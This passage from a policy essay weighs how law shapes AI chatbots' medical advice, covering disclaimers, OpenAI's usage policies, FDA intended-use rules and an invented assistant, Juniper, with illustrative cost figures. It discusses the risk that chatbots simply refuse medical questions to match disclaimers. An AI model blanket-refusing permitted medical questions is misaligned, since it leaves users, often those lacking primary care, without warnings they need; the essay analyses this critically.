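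The Unfair Competition Law may be easier to use than SB 53, because the state does not have to connect each statement to a catastrophe or overcome the good-faith exception. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of misleading communications or affected customers. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations.

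The deception claim depends on OpenAI having described its precautions in some detail. If the company had published nothing about monitoring or secure testing, the state would have had much less to call misleading. The nuisance claim does not depend on those descriptions, because it concerns the danger the testing created.

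## Do these rules change products or only the words used to sell them?

California's case against Tesla changed the name of a feature and left the car as it was. Most companies that face a rule about claims can likewise comply by changing either the product or its description, and changing the description is usually much cheaper.

### Four responses to a claim rule

Suppose the lab that makes Juniper, the invented assistant, has advertised that Juniper recognises heart attacks, and its lawyers point out that nobody has tested this. The lab can gather evidence, narrow the claim, add a disclaimer or stop mentioning heart attacks.

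Only the first response is likely to improve Juniper's answers, because testing reveals failures the lab can fix. But testing also creates legal risks. A regulator or an injured user's lawyer can demand the records of bad results, and if the lab advertises good results, the advertising is evidence that it intends Juniper for diagnosis.

The table compares the responses over one year, using invented figures. In it, 1,000 people having a heart attack describe it to Juniper, which wrongly reassures 100 of them. The expected legal cost is the chance of losing a case multiplied by the cost of losing, so a 10% chance of losing $20 million counts as $2 million.

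| Response | Cost of testing and retraining | Expected legal cost | People who rely on false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the untested claim | $0 | $2 million | 100 |
| Gather evidence and fix the failures | $5 million | $1 million | 40 |
| Narrow the claim to "explains heart health" | $0 | $200,000 | 100 |
| Keep the claim and add a disclaimer | $0 | $800,000 | 90 |
| Say nothing about hearts | $0 | $100,000 | 100 |

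Saying nothing costs the lab the least and protects none of the 100 people. Testing protects 60 of them but costs the lab 60 times as much.

The result changes if the lab also has to pay for each person who relies on false reassurance. Silence is still the cheapest response if the lab pays up to $70,000 a person, a disclaimer is cheapest between $70,000 and $104,000, and testing is cheapest above $104,000. Personal injury suits could make the lab pay for this harm. Advertising and device law mostly don't, because their penalties depend on what the lab said or failed to get authorised.

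The table also leaves out the money a claim can earn. If the heart attack claim brought in an extra $6 million a year in profit, the lab would have good reason to test it. A start-up that sells only a heart app has no business without such a claim, so it has to find the evidence or close. A lab can sell a general assistant as a tool for writing emails and computer code. Claim rules therefore put the most pressure on specialised products, even if far more people with chest pain ask a general assistant.

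Dropping a marketing claim reduces both legal risk and actual risk when the claim causes the dangerous use. Few people would photograph their moles with an app that didn't promise to assess them, and some drivers may watch the road more closely once a carmaker stops calling its system self-driving. But when people already use a product that way without being told to, as they do when they ask chatbots about their health, dropping the claim can reduce the legal risk without reducing the actual risk.

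### Disclaimers are disappearing from the answers

Users are most likely to see a disclaimer if it appears in the chatbot's answer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often chatbots' medical answers include one. They put 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches, to models that OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had released between 2022 and 2025. They also asked models that can read images to interpret 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images. They ran every prompt three times and counted explicit statements that the model was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice.

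For the text questions, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model contained a disclaimer. The share fell to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 never included one.

The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and even that model rarely gave disclaimers where they might matter most. It included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% about drug safety and interactions.

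The decline for images is less certain. Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But one of the four 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%, well above the reported 1.05%.

The study also did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They put 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised the patient to consult a professional, at least if symptoms continued. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, told patients plainly or urgently to seek care in 89% of its answers.

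This is probably better than the old disclaimers, because patients can act on "Go to the emergency department" but not on "I am an AI." The answers were also more urgent for more serious cases. But about a third of the questions described problems that people could initially manage at home, and most of the models usually recommended a doctor for those too, so the recommendation is a poor guide to who needs care.

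There is some evidence that warnings affect people's plans. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021), Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary had voice assistants add a warning to some medical answers. People who heard the warning were more likely to say they would talk to a doctor before acting. The experiment was small and measured only intentions, and people may ignore a warning they hear every day. Disclaimers may also fail to single out the dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no linear correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

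Sharma and colleagues could not determine why the disclaimers became less common, because the labs don't publish how they train this behaviour. The decline fits the labs' incentives, though. A lab can put a disclaimer in its terms of service at no expense and cite it in court, but repeating it in every answer irritates customers.

### OpenAI's policy and ChatGPT's answers

The October 29, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. ChatGPT kept giving such advice, though some people concluded that it had stopped. OpenAI said that the model's behaviour was unchanged, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* noted that earlier policies had contained a similar restriction. OpenAI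 launched ChatGPT Health less than three months after the policy update.

Two days before the policy took effect, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, said the model should give people information but leave "definitive advice" to professionals. In one example, a user asks why they get dizzy when they stand up. The approved answer explains that this is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure, then lists common causes and says when to see a doctor. The example gives only one unacceptable answer, "You have orthostatic hypotension."

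The approved answer is more useful and more honest about the uncertainty, but both answers give the user the same likely diagnosis. The Model Spec also marks a bare refusal to discuss a share purchase as a violation, so OpenAI clearly didn't want the model to withhold help. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026.

Lawyers saw the policy mainly as protection for the company. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, doubted this would be a sufficient defence. He expected the policy to hurt people who represent themselves in court, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice and OpenAI might have stronger grounds to countersue if they complained.

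OpenAI has since narrowed the ban. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional, and prohibit stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lump no longer appears to break the policy, so it reflects more accurately how people use the product.

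The new wording also exposes a double standard. A start-up that builds a symptom checker on OpenAI's model must involve a licensed professional if the checker gives tailored medical advice. OpenAI can offer ChatGPT Health without having a clinician review the answers, because the rule applies only to its customers.

### Should known use count as purpose?

One fix would let regulators infer a medical purpose when a lab knows that millions of people use its chatbot for medical advice. Martin and Peile argue for this in the case of ChatGPT Health in their Petrie-Flom Center essay. In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* (2023), the law professor Catherine Sharkey said the FDA has "rather broad authority" in this area. She compared chatbots with 23andMe's genetic tests, which some people had described as an information service outside the FDA's reach.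 Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines would have a similar effect on broadly marketed systems, but only for uses on the AI Act's list.

The FDA could, for example, presume that a product has a medical purpose once it handles a million medical conversations a week, and let the lab rebut that presumption by showing that it discourages such conversations. The FDA would probably need to amend its rule on intended use before it could rely solely on a seller's knowledge of how people use its product, and a court might still decide that only Congress could make that change.

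This repair would punish labs for finding out how people use their products. OpenAI had to analyse ChatGPT conversations to report how many people ask about health. If that number could legally make ChatGPT a medical device, other labs would have good reason not to count. Congress could require every large chatbot company to count and report medical use, but a company's duties would then depend on how people use its product rather than on what the company intends.

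### Should the product have to match its disclaimer?

A regulator could instead hold labs to their disclaimers. If a lab wrote that its chatbot was not for diagnosis, the lab would have to design it so that it seldom diagnosed anyone. Innolitics recommends something similar to makers of wellness chatbots. To check, the regulator could send the chatbot a few thousand messages about symptoms and count the answers that named a likely condition.

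This would need less legal change than the other repairs. The FTC could already argue that a disclaimer is deceptive if the product routinely contradicts it, and the FDA could explain in guidance how it would treat such a mismatch as evidence of intent. Weissman and colleagues found that a written instruction to the model was not enough, so labs would need to train the model further or filter its answers.

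Supporters of device approval have also put more weight on enforcement. In 2023, Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that chatbots offering medical advice need approval as medical devices. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Gilbert, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pragmatic middle ground" in which regulators would adapt approval to the strengths of language models, such as their ability to talk with patients, and meanwhile use existing law to remove clearly unsafe tools.

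The easiest way to make a product match its disclaimer is to have it refuse to answer. Juniper could respond to every question about chest pain with "I can't discuss medical issues," which would make the disclaimer true but wouldn't help someone having a heart attack. A better rule would treat answers differently according to the harm they can do. Telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance is a directive, but it is much less dangerous than telling them it can wait until Monday. Regulators could limit unsupported reassurance without restricting urgent referrals, although a lab that ruled out all reassurance would send many healthy people to hospital.

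### Should labs have to publish how well their chatbots perform?

A lab that says nothing about medicine has no claim to substantiate, so customers may never learn how well its chatbot handles medical questions. A disclosure law could require the largest labs to test their chatbots on common high-stakes uses, such as deciding whether a symptom needs urgent care, and publish the results. The duty would depend on how many people use the product, so a lab could not avoid it by changing its marketing.

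Two studies cited in the FDA's discussion paper include public reporting in a broader proposal, according to RAPS. There are also partial precedents. Texas made Pieces Technologies define the metrics it advertises, and SB 53 makes large labs publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A general duty to publish medical results would need a new statute, because the FTC's substantiation rule doesn't require publication and the FDA's powers depend on a product being a device. The statute would also have to require facts, such as error rates and test methods, to have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

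Published scores can mislead, however. Labs would train their models on whatever the test measured, and good scores might not lead to good results for users, as in the Oxford trial. A required test would therefore need human participants, or at least simulated patients who leave out information, and the tester would have to change the cases regularly.

The lab's lawyers would also worry that regulators could treat a page reporting how often Juniper recognises a heart attack as evidence that the lab intends Juniper for diagnosis. The statute would have to bar regulators from using the required figures that way, but still let them act if the lab put the same figures in an advertisement.

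With those protections, this seems the most promising repair. It would remove the advantage of staying silent and give regulators facts they need before deciding on anything stricter.

### Should AI have a licence, like a doctor?

The two studies that the FDA cites argue that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for existing device rules, and propose a system modelled on how doctors qualify. A model would have to pass licensing exams, be used under supervision, be re-examined periodically and have its results reported publicly. The FDA's competency assessment borrows from this idea but applies only to devices.

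A licence suits a general model better than device approval does in one respect, because it covers a broad field. A family doctor doesn't need separate approvals to treat coughs, rashes and back pain, but does have to know when to refer a patient to someone else. A regulator could judge a chatbot the same way, without first requiring a list of every question people might ask.

Putting this into law would be difficult. States license doctors under statutes written for people, so state legislatures would have to create a new kind of licence or Congress would have to set up a national one. They would also have to decide who loses the licence after a serious mistake, such as the lab that trained the model or the company that built the health app. Suspending a lab's licence could cut off millions of users at once.

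A medical exam predicts less about software than about people. Someone who passes has also spent years with patients, so examiners can reasonably assume that a graduate who knows the signs of a stroke will notice them in a patient. A model can pass the same exam and still give self-care advice without first asking the patient any questions. Its mistakes are also repeated more widely, since a doctor who misjudges asthma attacks endangers only that doctor's patients, while a popular model with the same flaw endangers everyone who asks it about one. Supervised practice and re-examination would help, though labs may replace a model before the supervision is over.

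### Would stricter rules take useful information away?

All of these repairs could make chatbots less helpful. A survey cited by Reis and colleagues found that people without regular access to primary care are particularly likely to ask a chatbot for medical advice. They would lose the most if labs responded to new rules by making their chatbots refuse medical questions.

The harm from a refusal is also hard to see. Of the 1,000 invented people who describe a heart attack to Juniper, it wrongly reassures 100 and tells 900 to get help. If 200 of those 900 would otherwise have stayed at home, a regulator that took away Juniper's medical answers would protect at most 100 people from false reassurance and leave 200 others without a warning they needed. Those 200 would never know what Juniper would have told them, whereas people it wrongly reassures can sue or appear in a newspaper.

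Free the People's *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA* adds that a test based on intent discourages improvement, because a lab that makes its chatbot better at diagnosis may turn it into a medical device. The incentive is real, but the article overstates its effect. OpenAI used feedback from hundreds of doctors to improve ChatGPT's medical answers, and advertised this. The test seems to discourage labs more from claiming that their chatbots can diagnose than from improving the answers.

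Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* defends mental health chatbots, which are cheap and available at night when therapists are scarce. It warns that device status would bring an annual registration fee of $11,423 and much larger costs for testing and paperwork. A leading lab could easily pay the fee, but the other costs could be too high for a small developer.

Reason's evidence of benefit partly undermines its conclusion. It reports that a chatbot called Therabot reduced depressive symptoms by 51%, but also argues that such chatbots don't treat any medical condition. Researchers built Therabot for mental health and tested it in a clinical trial, which is roughly what device law requires of a seller. Their result is weak evidence of how an untested general assistant would perform. Reason also cites a study by the developers of another chatbot, Ash, in which 72% of users reported feeling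 less lonely after ten weeks. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many would have felt better anyway.

The best reply to the access objection is that the balance of benefit and harm has to be measured. If nobody knows how many of the 900 would have stayed at home, a lab can't show that Juniper saves lives, nor can a regulator show that removing it would. The Oxford trial found no benefit from chatbots, but it used models that are now old. This uncertainty is a reason to require testing, but unless there is good evidence of serious harm, it is a poor reason to take away a general chatbot's medical answers while the tests are under way.

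Device rules changed 23andMe's product, but also interrupted its sale. In November 2013 the FDA told the company to stop selling its genetic health test without authorisation. The company stopped giving health reports to new American customers, but still sold them ancestry results and their raw genetic data. The FDA authorised a first test for carriers of a rare disease in 2015 and reports on the risk of ten conditions in 2017, and customers eventually got reports with better evidence behind them. In the meantime, some took their raw data to websites that interpreted it without FDA review. People whose chatbot stopped answering medical questions could similarly turn to a model they can download and run themselves, which no regulator could easily recall.
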